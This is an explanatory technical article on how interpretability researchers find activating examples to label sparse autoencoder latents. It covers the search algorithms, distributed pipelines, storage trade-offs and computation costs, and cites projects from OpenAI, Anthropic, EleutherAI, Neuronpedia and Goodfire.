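# The cost of finding activating examples before dictionary latents can be labelled

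## What has to happen before a latent can be labelled?

Labelling a latent means writing a short, plain-language description of the texts on which one unit of a sparse autoencoder is active. A sparse autoencoder splits the internal state of a language model into thousands or millions of these units, far too many for people to describe by hand, so interpretability researchers have a second language model write the descriptions. Before it can start, they have to give it texts on which each latent is active, and the only standard way to find these is to run the model under study on a great deal of text.

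### Tokens, activations and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a series of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and processes the result further, so the vector for "bank" at a middle layer can differ depending on whether the preceding text was about rivers or loans. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. The subject model is the model whose activations researchers want to explain.

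The obvious units to label are neurons, which each output a single number per token. They make poor units. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and no sensible label covers all of that. A common hypothesis is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. The set it learns is called a dictionary, and each entry in it is a latent. (Many papers write "feature" where this text has "latent".)

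The encoder half of the SAE takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ and computes one number for every latent $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ holds the latent's encoder weights, $b_i$ is a constant, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder half then tries to rebuild the activation from those numbers:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

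where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the latent's direction and $\mathbf{b}$ another constant. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this form on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from the AI company Anthropic; other dictionaries use a different rule in place of ReLU. Training pulls $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ towards $\mathbf{x}$ and at the same time penalises large latent values, and the penalty pushes most latents to exactly zero on any given token. A latent fires on a token when its value there is above zero.

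A toy case makes this concrete. Take activations of only three numbers, a dictionary of four latents, and the sentence "Neil crossed the bridge in fog". Suppose the activation for "bridge" is (2, 1, −1), and latent 2 has encoder weights (2, 0, −1) and a constant of −1. Multiplying and adding gives 5, the constant brings that down to 4, and so latent 2 fires with strength 4. If the activation for "fog" is (0.5, 2, 1), the sum is 0, the constant takes it to −1, and ReLU returns zero. To rebuild "bridge", the decoder multiplies the latent's direction, say (0.5, 0.25, −0.2), by 4 and gets (2, 1, −0.8), which is close to the original. Repeating the encoding for every token and every latent might give this:

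| Token | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| crossed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| bridge | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| fog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

L0 is the average number of latents that fire per token. The table has six non-zero entries over six tokens, so L0 is 1. A latent's firing rate is the fraction of tokens on which it fires, which is one half for latent 2 and one sixth for latent 1. The firing rates of all the latents add up to L0, so the average firing rate is L0 divided by the number of latents in the dictionary.

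The columns have no names because dictionaries come without them. Latent 1 could be labelled "Neil", "any man's first name" or "the first token of a text". One sentence isn't enough to tell which is right, but a few dozen more on which the latent fires probably would be. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, lists a real latent of this kind with the label 'occurrences of the name "Neil"'. It comes from a 32,768-latent dictionary for the small version of GPT-2 (an older OpenAI model). The latent's page draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in all.

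Latent 4 is silent, meaning that it didn't fire on anything in the corpus, which here is one sentence. It may be useless, or it may respond to something the corpus lacks. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of their model's training tokens. That latent might never fire on a collection of English novels. Whether a latent is silent therefore depends on both the latent and the corpus. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) found that the share of silent latents changed when they changed the text.

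Calling a latent "dead" is a stronger claim, but in practice it also rests on a finite sample. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens. About 2% of their 1-million-latent dictionary was dead, 35% of the 4-million one and 65% of the 34-million one. A latent that fires once in 50 million tokens would probably be counted as dead even though it works. Bricken and colleagues found that, over 100 million examples, 168 of 4,096 latents never fired and another 292 fired on fewer than one example in a million.

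### From corpus to label

The usual procedure runs like this:

1. Run the subject model over a corpus and take the activation for each token at the chosen layer.
2. Put each activation through the encoder, and record which latents fire, where, and how strongly.
3. For each latent, select some short texts from that record. These are its activating examples.
4. Show the examples to the explainer, the language model that writes the label.
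5. Score the label by checking how well another model can use it to predict where the latent fires.

Paulo and colleagues, for instance, took a sample of 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a large public text collection, and processed it in pieces of 256 tokens. Fewer than 60 latents fired on each token. For every latent, they then showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 examples of 32 tokens each, or 1,280 tokens from the sample. They put markers around the tokens where the latent fired and listed the strength of each activation after the text.

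Only the first step needs the subject model. Encoding needs the activations and the SAE, and selecting examples needs no model. Someone with the saved examples could write and score the labels a year later on a different machine, without access to the subject model. This is also fairly cheap. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, put the price of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents at $1,300 in calls to Llama 3.1. However, Paulo and colleagues also tried a test that requires running the subject model again, because it changes a latent's value while the model generates text and then measures how well the label matches the effect.

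### Why the weights are not enough

The encoder weights of every latent are sitting on disk. Why not read the label off them and skip the corpus?

A latent's weights refer to positions in an activation, and those positions have no names either. Latent 2 in the toy dictionary has weights (2, 0, −1), so it fires when the first number in the activation is large and the third is small. Which texts make the first number large depends on everything the layers below have done. Paulo and colleagues similarly argue that explaining a latent by its inputs means approximating the subject model's computation up to that latent, and they expect this to get harder as subject models become more capable. Running the model on real text performs that computation exactly, at least for the texts in the corpus.

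One approximation appears in OpenAI's data release for GPT-2, which lists the tokens with the largest input weights for each neuron. According to the project's documentation, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, the calculation takes a token's starting vector, rescales it, and multiplies it by the neuron's input weights, leaving out the layers in between. This may be a tolerable guess near the bottom of the model, but forty layers up it omits a lot of processing, and it gives "bank" the same weight whether the text is about rivers or loans.

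A latent's effect on the output is easier to determine. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, the path from a latent to the predicted next token is close to linear, so they could use the weights to list the tokens that each latent makes more likely. They gave the top and bottom of that list to the explainer along with the examples. The list is useful evidence, but it describes what happens after a latent fires, and the label is supposed to describe when it fires. Even *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), which starts from neuron weights, uses text for evaluation. To compare two descriptions, it prompts a model to judge them against a sequence that strongly activates the neuron.

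### Why scoring needs texts on which nothing happens

Suppose the explainer labels latent 2 "English words". The label fits every activating example but is still useless. We can only discover this by checking texts that contain English words but don't activate the latent.

Paulo and colleagues therefore treat a label as a classifier. In their detection test, a model gets the label and a mixed set of texts and has to pick out the ones on which the latent fires. To compare methods, they used 100 firing and 100 non-firing texts for each of about 500 latents. If labels are written and scored on different texts, each latent needs 140 activating examples, 40 for writing the label and 100 for scoring it.

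Almost any text can serve as a non-firing example, but choosing useful ones takes more thought. A label such as 'the word "the"' will seem accurate on random text even if the latent fires on "the" only in writing about machine learning. Bricken and colleagues addressed this by including texts in which the tokens that most strongly activate the latent appear in other contexts. These made up 20 of the 60 scoring examples and 10 of the 49 given to the explainer. Both sets also included purely random texts.

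Scoring labels only on random texts has the opposite problem. Bricken and colleagues found that when they weighted their scores to match ordinary text, a label could do well by predicting zero almost everywhere. This is because a rare latent is inactive on almost all text. Scoring therefore also needs texts that activate the latent, which have to come from the same search.

### From neurons to latents

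The procedure predates the dictionaries. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which they used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL. This is the largest GPT-2, with 307,200 such neurons (6,400 in each of 48 layers). To score an explanation, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's value on each token, then measured how well the predictions correlated with the true values.

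Sources differ on how much text OpenAI's method searched. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens, or 3.84 million tokens, with the top five excerpts given to GPT-4. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports 50,000 examples and the top 20. The first set of figures seems more reliable, because Lee and colleagues modified OpenAI's code for their own experiments and *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) also reports five excerpts. Either way, the corpus was small, at a few million tokens.

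OpenAI's summary, which has the same title as the paper, reports that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Explanations for a little over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, scored 0.8 or more. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the most confident explanations. Part of the problem, as Bricken and colleagues point out, is that a neuron with several unrelated meanings can appear to have just one if you only look at its strongest examples.

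That was a reason to switch from neurons to latents. One of Bricken's co-authors rated both for interpretability on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for latents. One person's ratings of 162 units are limited evidence, but the gap is very large. Within eight months the same group had moved from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet and dictionaries of up to 34 million latents.

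Moving from neurons to dictionary latents improved the labels but made activating examples much harder to find. On the random examples in Bricken and colleagues' scoring, 54% of a neuron's values were zero on average, so a neuron was active nearly half the time. For latents, 88% of values were zero, which is hard to reconcile with the firing rates in the same paper, typically between one token in a thousand and one in a million. The firing rates are better evidence because they come from a far larger sample. Latents also fire rarely in larger dictionaries. Fewer than 300 latents fired per token in Templeton's 34-million-latent dictionary, so the average firing rate was below nine in a million, or about 26 in a million if dead latents are excluded.

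OpenAI's 2023 corpus contains 3.84 million tokens. A neuron that is active 46% of the time would fire on about 1.8 million of them, which makes it easy to pick five good excerpts. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would be expected to fire about four times in the entire corpus, too few to supply the 40 examples that Paulo and colleagues show their explainer.

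## How are activating examples found for millions of latents?

A single pass over the corpus can find activating examples for every latent in a dictionary, because putting one activation through the encoder gives the values of all the latents. The same pass can serve many dictionaries, because the subject model produces activations at every layer when it predicts the next token. In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 544 dictionaries, with about 37 million latents in total, covering every layer of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. One of these models, Qwen3.5-27B, has 64 layers with two dictionaries each, and one run over a corpus would supply the activations for all 10 million of its latents.

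The hard part is deciding which firings to keep. Neuronpedia lists a latent in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, that fires on 0.073% of tokens. At that rate, it fires roughly 89,000 times in the approximately 122 million tokens the page draws on. An explainer reads only a few dozen examples, but nobody knows which firings are the strongest until all the tokens have been processed.

### One machine, one pass

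The simplest program works through the corpus in order and keeps two short lists for each latent. One list holds the $k$ tokens on which the latent has fired most strongly so far. The other is a random sample of $r$ tokens on which it has fired at all, since the strongest examples can give a misleading picture of the rest. For each piece of text, the program runs the subject model and encodes the activations. Each time a latent fires on a token, it does the following:

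1. Add one to the latent's count of firings.
2. Compare the new value with the weakest entry in the latent's list of strongest tokens, and replace the entry if the new value is higher.
3. Decide at random whether the token goes into the latent's random sample.

It then throws the activations away and moves on to the next piece of text.

Step 2 must find the weakest entry quickly, so programmers usually keep the list as a heap, a partly sorted structure that always has its smallest member at the front. Most firings then require only one comparison. If strong and weak firings arrive in random order, the $n$-th firing has only a $k/n$ chance of being among the $k$ strongest so far. For the Gemma latent, which has 89,000 firings, only about 190 would enter a list of 20.

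The random sample is harder to collect, because the number of times a latent will fire is unknown in advance. Keeping every hundredth firing would leave 890 examples of the Gemma latent and probably none of a latent that fires 30 times. Reservoir sampling avoids this problem. It puts the first $r$ firings into the sample, then adds the $n$-th firing with probability $r/n$, replacing an existing entry chosen at random.

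This gives every firing the same chance of being in the sample, at whatever point the corpus ends. Suppose that after $n-1$ firings each of them is in the sample with probability $r/(n-1)$. An entry loses its place at the next firing only if the newcomer goes in, which has probability $r/n$, and lands on that particular entry, which has probability $1/r$. The two multiply to $1/n$, so the chance that an earlier firing is still in the sample is

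$$\frac{r}{n-1}\times\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)=\frac{r}{n}$$

and the newcomer's chance is also $r/n$.

For example, the program might track latent 2 from the toy dictionary, which fired on "bridge", over the ten-token stream "She crossed the old bridge, then a railway viaduct", where the comma counts as a token. Both lists have two places. At the latent's $n$-th firing, the program updates the random sample by drawing a random whole number from 1 to $n$. If it draws 1 or 2, the new example takes that place in the sample. Otherwise, the sample stays the same.

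| Token | Value | Firing | Two strongest so far | Draw | Random sample so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | | | | |
| crossed | 1 | 1 | crossed (1) | | crossed |
| the | 0.5 | 2 | crossed (1), the (0.5) | | crossed, the |
| old | 0 | | no change | | no change |
| bridge | 4 | 3 | bridge (4), crossed (1) | 3 | crossed, the |
| , | 0 | | no change | | no change |
| then | 0 | | no change | | no change |
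| a | 0 | | no change | | no change |
| railway | 0.8 | 4 | bridge (4), crossed (1) | 1 | railway, the |
| viaduct | 3 | 5 | bridge (4), viaduct (3) | 4 | railway, the |

The value for "railway" is too low for the list of strongest tokens, but the draw puts it in the random sample, where it replaces "crossed". The program ends with "bridge" and "viaduct" as the top examples and two weak firings as the random ones. Each of the five firings had a two-in-five chance of ending up in the random sample. The counts take no extra work, and they give each latent's firing rate (here one half) and show which latents never fired.

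A real program would record positions ("text 4,812, token 77") and fetch the surrounding words afterwards. It might also rank whole excerpts by their highest value, so that one document that mentions a bridge twenty times doesn't fill the list. Some projects need only the strongest examples. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They tested 768 latents by giving GPT-4o the 20 contexts where each latent fired most strongly.

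### Why one machine is not enough

Anthropic's post *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (June 2024) describes how the company's researchers began with a single job and quickly outgrew it. Memory is one reason. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, but each activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. For activations of that size, an encoder with 34 million latents would have 139 billion weights, about 17 times as many as the whole Llama model. The lists of examples also take up memory, with up to 7.5 billion entries at 220 per latent. Time is the other reason, since a single machine has to apply all those weights to one token after another.

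Anthropic's solution was to divide the work among many jobs. Its corpus for this purpose had 100 million tokens, and the output went to web pages on which researchers browse latents. The team wanted examples at many different strengths as well as the strongest ones. The subject model took no part in the search, because the team had already run it and saved its activations in Amazon's cloud storage. The work then took four passes:

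| Pass | One job handles | It reads | It writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | a slice of the corpus and a group of latents | the saved activations in its slice | for each latent, the K strongest tokens and 10 × K random tokens on which it fires |
| Merge | a group of latents | the lists from every slice | one pair of lists per latent for the whole corpus |
| Regroup | a slice of the corpus | the merged lists and the saved activations in its slice | one file per group of latents, with the activations that its examples need |
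| Read out | a group of latents | its own files from every slice | each latent's value on the tokens around each example |

Anthropic doesn't give K or the number of slices, so the figures below are only an illustration. Suppose K is 20, which makes 220 examples per latent, and the dictionary has a million latents.

### Selecting and merging

If the team cuts the corpus into 100 slices of a million tokens and the dictionary into 10 groups of 100,000 latents, the Select pass consists of 1,000 jobs that can run independently. Each job loads the encoder weights for its group of latents, processes its slice of the corpus, and keeps a list of the strongest activations and a random sample, much as the program for one machine does.

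Dividing the latents among jobs works with ReLU because whether a latent fires depends only on the activation and that latent's own weights. Many newer dictionaries instead use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latent values on each token and sets the others to zero. Deng and colleagues used it with 50 or 100 latents per token. A job that computes only a tenth of the latents can't determine whether one of them fires under TopK, because latents in other groups may have higher values. After training their dictionaries with TopK, He and colleagues replaced it with a fixed threshold. Whether a latent fires then no longer depends on the others, so the dictionary can be split.

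Merging the lists of strongest tokens from each slice gives the same result as searching the whole corpus at once. Any token among the 20 strongest in the corpus must also be among the 20 strongest in its own slice, so it is on one of the lists. In the toy example, the first five tokens would yield "bridge" (4) and "crossed" (1), and the last five "viaduct" (3) and "railway" (0.8). The two strongest of those four are "bridge" and "viaduct", as before.

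Random samples are easier to get wrong. If a latent fires 9,800 times in one slice and 200 times in another, and each slice contributes a sample of 200, picking at random from the combined 400 would take about half of the final sample from the second slice, which has only 2% of the firings. One remedy is to weight each slice by its number of firings. Another is to assign a random number to every firing as it occurs and keep the firings with the lowest numbers, so that these lists merge the same way as the lists of strongest tokens. Anthropic's post doesn't specify which method the team used.

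### The problem of scattered reads

After the merge, the researchers know where each latent's examples are, but they have the latent's value on only one token per example. To display an example, or to show an explainer how strongly the latent fires on each word, they also need its values on the surrounding tokens. They get these by fetching the saved activations for those tokens and encoding them again.

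Anthropic first assigned each job a group of latents and had it load the activations for their examples. This worked poorly because the files follow the order of the corpus and the examples are scattered throughout it. Suppose a job handles 1,000 latents with up to 220,000 examples in total. At 32 tokens per example, it needs at most 7 million of the 100 million activations. It can either make 220,000 small, scattered reads or read all the activations and discard at least 93% of them. A million latents would require a thousand such jobs, and each would have the same two options.

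The Regroup pass removes the problem by reading the activations in the order they are stored. Each job reads its slice once, from beginning to end, and copies each activation that an example needs into the file for the right group of latents. The job for each group then opens that group's 100 files, one from each slice, encodes all the activations in them, and writes the values in a format the website can display.

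The Select jobs have the neighbouring values in memory and could save them at the start to avoid all this, but about 99% of the saved values would be discarded. Each of the 100 slices may yield 220 examples of a latent, for a total of 22,000, and only 220 of those survive the merge.

Anthropic's team had run into a similar problem with training data. Training an autoencoder requires activations in random order, and in the team's early shuffling method, each job read all of the training data to write out its own share. This took hours at first, and days once there were 100 billion activations. In the newer method, each job reads only its own part of the data and distributes the activations among files by where they should end up in the shuffled order. If the files are still too large to shuffle in memory, the team repeats the process on them.

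### Storing every firing first

Researchers using Delphi, the open-source EleutherAI library that grew out of the work of Paulo and colleagues, save every non-zero latent value first and choose examples afterwards, whereas Anthropic's jobs select which firings to keep during the search. According to EleutherAI's documentation, the saved cache contains the values, their locations, and the tokens of the corpus.

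For the ten-token sentence, the cache for latent 2 would contain five entries: 1 at position 2, 0.5 at position 3, 4 at position 5, 0.8 at position 9 and 3 at position 10. Any position without an entry has the value zero. These entries are enough to rebuild the whole row of values around "bridge" without running the subject model or the encoder again. Delphi also divides its files by latent, so one group of latents can be loaded without reading the others.

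To choose the examples, a constructor then cuts the cached text into windows around the firings, and a sampler divides those windows between writing the label and scoring it. A researcher who wants 60 examples instead of 40, longer windows, or random firings rather than the strongest can change a setting and rerun only this part. The constructor can also find texts that are similar in meaning to the activating examples but don't activate the latent. Anthropic's method keeps only what was listed during the search, so recovering anything else takes another pass over the saved activations.

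Delphi's cache is flexible, but it grows with the corpus. It has one entry for every firing, so its length is the number of tokens multiplied by L0. A corpus of 10 million tokens with an L0 of 50 produces 500 million entries, and 100 million tokens with an L0 of 300 produces 30 billion. Lists of 220 entries for each of a million latents never exceed 220 million entries, regardless of corpus length. Delphi's approach therefore suits a search of moderate size whose results people will want to use in several ways, while Anthropic's makes more sense for a very long corpus.

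EleutherAI recommends caching at least 10 million tokens. Its example command caches 10 million and then labels 100 latents from one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Labelling only 100 latents means running the explainer less, but the subject model still has to process all 10 million tokens.

### How much text do projects search?

Anthropic searched ten times as many tokens as Delphi's example command does, and many public searches cover fewer than either. The table gives the size of each corpus. For Neuronpedia's pages, the token count is the number of prompts multiplied by their length, and the date is when the dictionary was released or published. "By 2026" marks dictionaries for which only the web page has a date.

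| Search | Date | Texts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, neurons of GPT-2 XL (figures from Lee and colleagues) | May 2023 | 60,000 of 64 tokens | 3.8 million |
| Anthropic, visualisation pipeline | June 2024 | | 100 million |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | 24,576 of 128 tokens | 3.1 million |
| Neuronpedia, Llama Scope | October 2024 | 24,576 of 128 tokens | 3.1 million |
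| EleutherAI, Delphi's example command | 2024 (copyright notice) | pieces of 256 tokens | 10 million |
| Paulo and colleagues | 2025 | pieces of 256 tokens | 10 million |
| Neuronpedia, transcoders for Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 16,384 of 128 tokens | 2.1 million |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 27B | December 2025 | 238,145 of 512 tokens | 122 million |
| Neuronpedia, Pythia-70M | by 2026 | 32,768 of 128 tokens | 4.2 million |
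| Neuronpedia, cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B | by 2026 | 16,384 of 128 tokens | 2.1 million |
| Neuronpedia, Qwen3-32B | by 2026 | 16,384 of 128 tokens | 2.1 million |
| Neuronpedia, Qwen3.5-4B | by 2026 | 16,384 of 128 tokens | 2.1 million |

A transcoder is a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reads what goes into one processing step of a layer and predicts what comes out, and researchers label its latents in the same way. (A cross-layer transcoder predicts the outputs of later layers as well.)

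The corpora searched for examples have not grown steadily with the models or the dictionaries. The searches for the Qwen dictionaries used less text than OpenAI used for GPT-2's neurons in 2023, although neurons fire far more often than latents. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) credits the Qwen3-4B transcoders to Hanna and colleagues. Each transcoder has 163,840 latents, and the search for their examples covered about 13 tokens per latent.

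The exception is Gemma Scope 2, for which Neuronpedia searched 39 times as much text as it had for the first Gemma Scope, released in July 2024 (Google DeepMind, 2024). The first search used the Pile, a large general collection, while the Gemma 3 27B page draws on two collections of conversations with chatbots. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) took user prompts from the same two collections when they adapted the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries to the chat versions of the models. The job was big enough that Neuronpedia expected to finish the uploads and labels on 26 January 2026, the month after the release, according to its *Gemma Scope 2* page.

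Some pages built on short searches have no activating examples. One Neuronpedia page for a Llama Scope latent has neither examples nor a label. On another page, for a latent in the Qwen3-4B transcoders, a user asked GPT-5 for a label. In place of a label, the page now displays a statement that there isn't enough evidence, because the latent ["never activates in the provided text"]. The searches covered only two or three million tokens, so neither page is good evidence that its latent is dead.

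The same projects have published larger token counts, but for other tasks. He and colleagues used 50 million tokens to measure how well their dictionaries reconstruct activations, and McDougall and colleagues used about 51 million to measure firing rates. According to Alibaba Cloud, Deng and colleagues used 500 million tokens to train the dictionaries in Qwen-Scope, which Neuronpedia lists as a May 2026 release.

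## How much computation does the search take?

Each token in the corpus requires computation in both the subject model and the encoder. A simple formula gives the number of multiplications and additions. With many or very large dictionaries, the encoder needs more of these operations than the subject model does.

### Counting operations

To compute latent 2's value on "bridge" in the toy dictionary, the encoder multiplies each of the activation's three numbers by a weight, sums the products with two additions, and adds the constant with one more. That makes six operations, two for each weight, so all four latents take 24. With activations of $d$ numbers and a dictionary of $M$ latents, the encoder needs $2dM$ operations per token.

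The count doesn't fall when few latents fire, because the encoder has to compute all $M$ values to find out which ones are above zero. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this full calculation as the expensive part of using a large dictionary. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives the same cost, proportional to $d$ times $M$, for ordinary encoders. (It also proposes an encoder that refines its values over several steps, and each step costs about as much again.)

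Sparsity reduces the decoder's computation, because the decoder needs only the directions of the latents that fired. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, used this to cut the operations in a training step by a factor of up to six in theory. The encoder's calculation was the one part they couldn't shrink, and in practice it took up much of the remaining computation. A search for examples doesn't use the decoder, so the only dictionary computation it needs is the encoder's.

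The same counting works for the subject model. Nearly all of its work is multiplying vectors by weight matrices, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A model that uses $N$ parameters on each token therefore needs about $2N$ operations per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ is much smaller than the total number of parameters, because each token passes through only a few of the model's many blocks of weights. The estimate excludes comparing tokens with one another, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. For Llama 3.1 8B and pieces of 256 tokens, this adds less than 1%.

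The total per token is

$$C = 2N + 2dM$$

and the encoder costs more than the subject model when

$$M > \frac{N}{d}$$

If a search covers several dictionaries, $M$ is the total number of latents in them, since the subject model still runs only once. If the search covers a single layer, the researchers can stop the model there and count only the parameters up to that point.

### Small dictionaries and large ones

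Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, and its activations have 4,096 numbers each, according to *Confidence Without Cause* (2026). By the formula, encoding takes more computation than running the model once a dictionary has more than about 2 million latents. Most single dictionaries are far smaller. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) uses one with 131,072 latents on this model. Encoding with it takes about 1.1 billion operations per token, compared with 16 billion for the model, so the dictionary adds only 7% to the computation.

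With one dictionary of that size at each of the 32 layers, there are 4.2 million latents in total, and encoding takes 34 billion operations per token, more than twice as many as running the model. Encoding and running the model would take the same amount of computation at about 61,000 latents per layer.

The table gives the formula's results for these two cases and for three sets of dictionaries from earlier sections. All its operation counts are calculated, not measured.

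| Subject model and dictionaries | Latents | Model (billion operations per token) | Encoder (billion operations per token) | Encoder ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one layer | 131,072 | 16 | 1.1 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, every layer | 4.2 million | 16 | 34 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, two dictionaries per layer | 10 million | 54 | 100 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B, three dictionaries per layer | 49 million | 54 | 490 | 9 |
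| Claude 3 Sonnet, one layer | 34 million | not public | 560 | unknown |

The Qwen and Gemma rows assume activations of 5,000 numbers, close to the 5,120 that *Confidence Without Cause* lists for a model with 32 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries of two sizes at three places in each of Gemma's roughly 62 layers. The table counts one dictionary of the larger size, with about 262,000 latents, at each place. Encoding activations to find examples for all those latents takes roughly nine times as much computation as running Gemma.

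Anthropic hasn't published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, so the last row uses an assumed width of 8,192 numbers. At that width, encoding one token takes as many operations as running an ordinary model with about 280 billion parameters. The number of operations is proportional to the assumed width. Anthropic's search used saved activations, so encoding was nearly all of its computation. Encoding 100 million tokens at the assumed width takes about $5.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations.

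Encoding only the 12 million live latents would take around 200 billion operations per token instead of 560 billion, but it would miss any rare latents wrongly counted as dead.

Large dictionaries also use a lot of working memory. The encoder produces 34 million values for each token before ReLU sets most of them to zero. At two bytes per value, a batch of 1,000 tokens needs 68 GB, which is most of the memory on a large GPU. Gao and colleagues found that these intermediate values took up much of their memory too. They split their largest dictionary, with 16 million latents for GPT-4, into 512 parts. Because they used TopK, the parts had to exchange their highest values to determine which latents fired on each token, and the team capped how many values each part could send.

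### From operations to time

How long a search takes depends on how many operations the GPUs perform per second. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* tests DMI, a tool for copying activations out of a running model. Qwen3-4B processed 23,995 tokens per second while DMI copied its activations on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU first sold in 2020. At 8 billion operations per token, that is about 190 trillion operations per second, or roughly 60% of the 312 trillion that Nvidia lists as the chip's maximum.

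At this speed, Qwen3-4B would take seven minutes to process the 10 million tokens in Delphi's example command. Llama 3.1 8B, with twice as many parameters, would take about 14. If the encoder ran at the same rate, encoding 100 million tokens with the 34-million-latent dictionary would take one such GPU about 80 hours, or 100 of them less than an hour.

Simpler programs can be far slower. In *Confidence Without Cause*, one pass through Llama 3.1 8B took 0.4 seconds with TransformerLens, a popular research library, at the prompt lengths used in the study. If every 256-token piece took that long, 10 million tokens would take 39,000 passes and more than four hours. The comparison with the 14-minute estimate is rough because the hardware and prompts differ, but the number of operations per token is the same.

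A large part of such gaps comes from the time a GPU spends fetching the model's weights from its memory before it can calculate with them. Llama 3.1 8B occupies 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so a GPU that can fetch 2 TB per second needs 8 milliseconds to fetch all the weights once. The calculations for a single token would take less than a tenth of a millisecond. To use the GPU efficiently, a program has to process many tokens each time it fetches the weights.

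When a model generates text, which engineers call decode, it must choose each token before it can begin the next. Working on a single text, the GPU in this example could generate at most 125 tokens per second. When the text already exists, the model can process all its tokens in one pass, which engineers call prefill.

Searching an existing corpus requires only prefill. Researchers who want the corpus to include the model's own answers, as McDougall and colleagues did for the chat versions of Gemma, also have to generate those answers. They can do this once and then run the search on the saved text.

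### Harvesting activations from a trillion-parameter model

The most detailed public account of this work at large scale is *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire. It is by Michael Anderson, Michael Byun and Tucker Fross, and is dated 25 February 2026 on Goodfire's blog. The team collected activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

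Goodfire wanted activations for 3 billion tokens. At 100 tokens per second, collecting them would have taken 347 days. Its system processed 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs, and ten such machines finished in about six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler program on the same hardware would have taken close to a week.

To reach this speed, the team modified SGLang, an open-source inference server, which is a program that runs language models efficiently for many users. Inference servers rearrange the text they receive to keep GPUs busy, so the team had to track which activation belonged to which token.

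The first complication is that SGLang batches unrelated texts by joining their tokens into one long row, while blocking each text from influencing the others. If it joins texts of four, six and five tokens, the eighth activation in the row belongs to the fourth token of the second text. An off-by-one error here would be serious for labelling and easy to miss. The examples for a latent that fires on "bridge" would all highlight the word after it, and an explainer could write a plausible label about what follows bridges.

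SGLang also splits long texts into chunks and processes them in separate passes, so one document's activations can arrive at different times. If the chunks have 4,096 tokens, the 77th activation in the second chunk belongs to token 4,173 of the document. Goodfire's program adds each chunk's starting position to the position within the chunk, and tags the result so that later programs can reassemble the document.

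When the model is split over eight GPUs, each GPU holds a slice of the weights and computes only part of a layer's result, so an activation copied at the wrong moment would be incomplete. At certain points, the GPUs add their partial results together, and each then has the whole activation. Goodfire copies activations at one of these points, after the layer has finished, so it doesn't need code to assemble the pieces.

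The activations then have to leave the GPU. Making the model wait while they travel to the host computer and onto a disk would waste much of the speed gained so far. Goodfire does the copying in three stages that run alongside the model:

1. The GPU copies the activations to a reserved area of its own memory, which is fast, and the program puts a short note in a queue with their location and the details needed to identify their tokens. The model carries on immediately.
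2. A separate process on the host computer works through the queue and moves the activations into the host's memory.
3. Another process separates them by text, attaches their positions, compresses them and writes them to disk.

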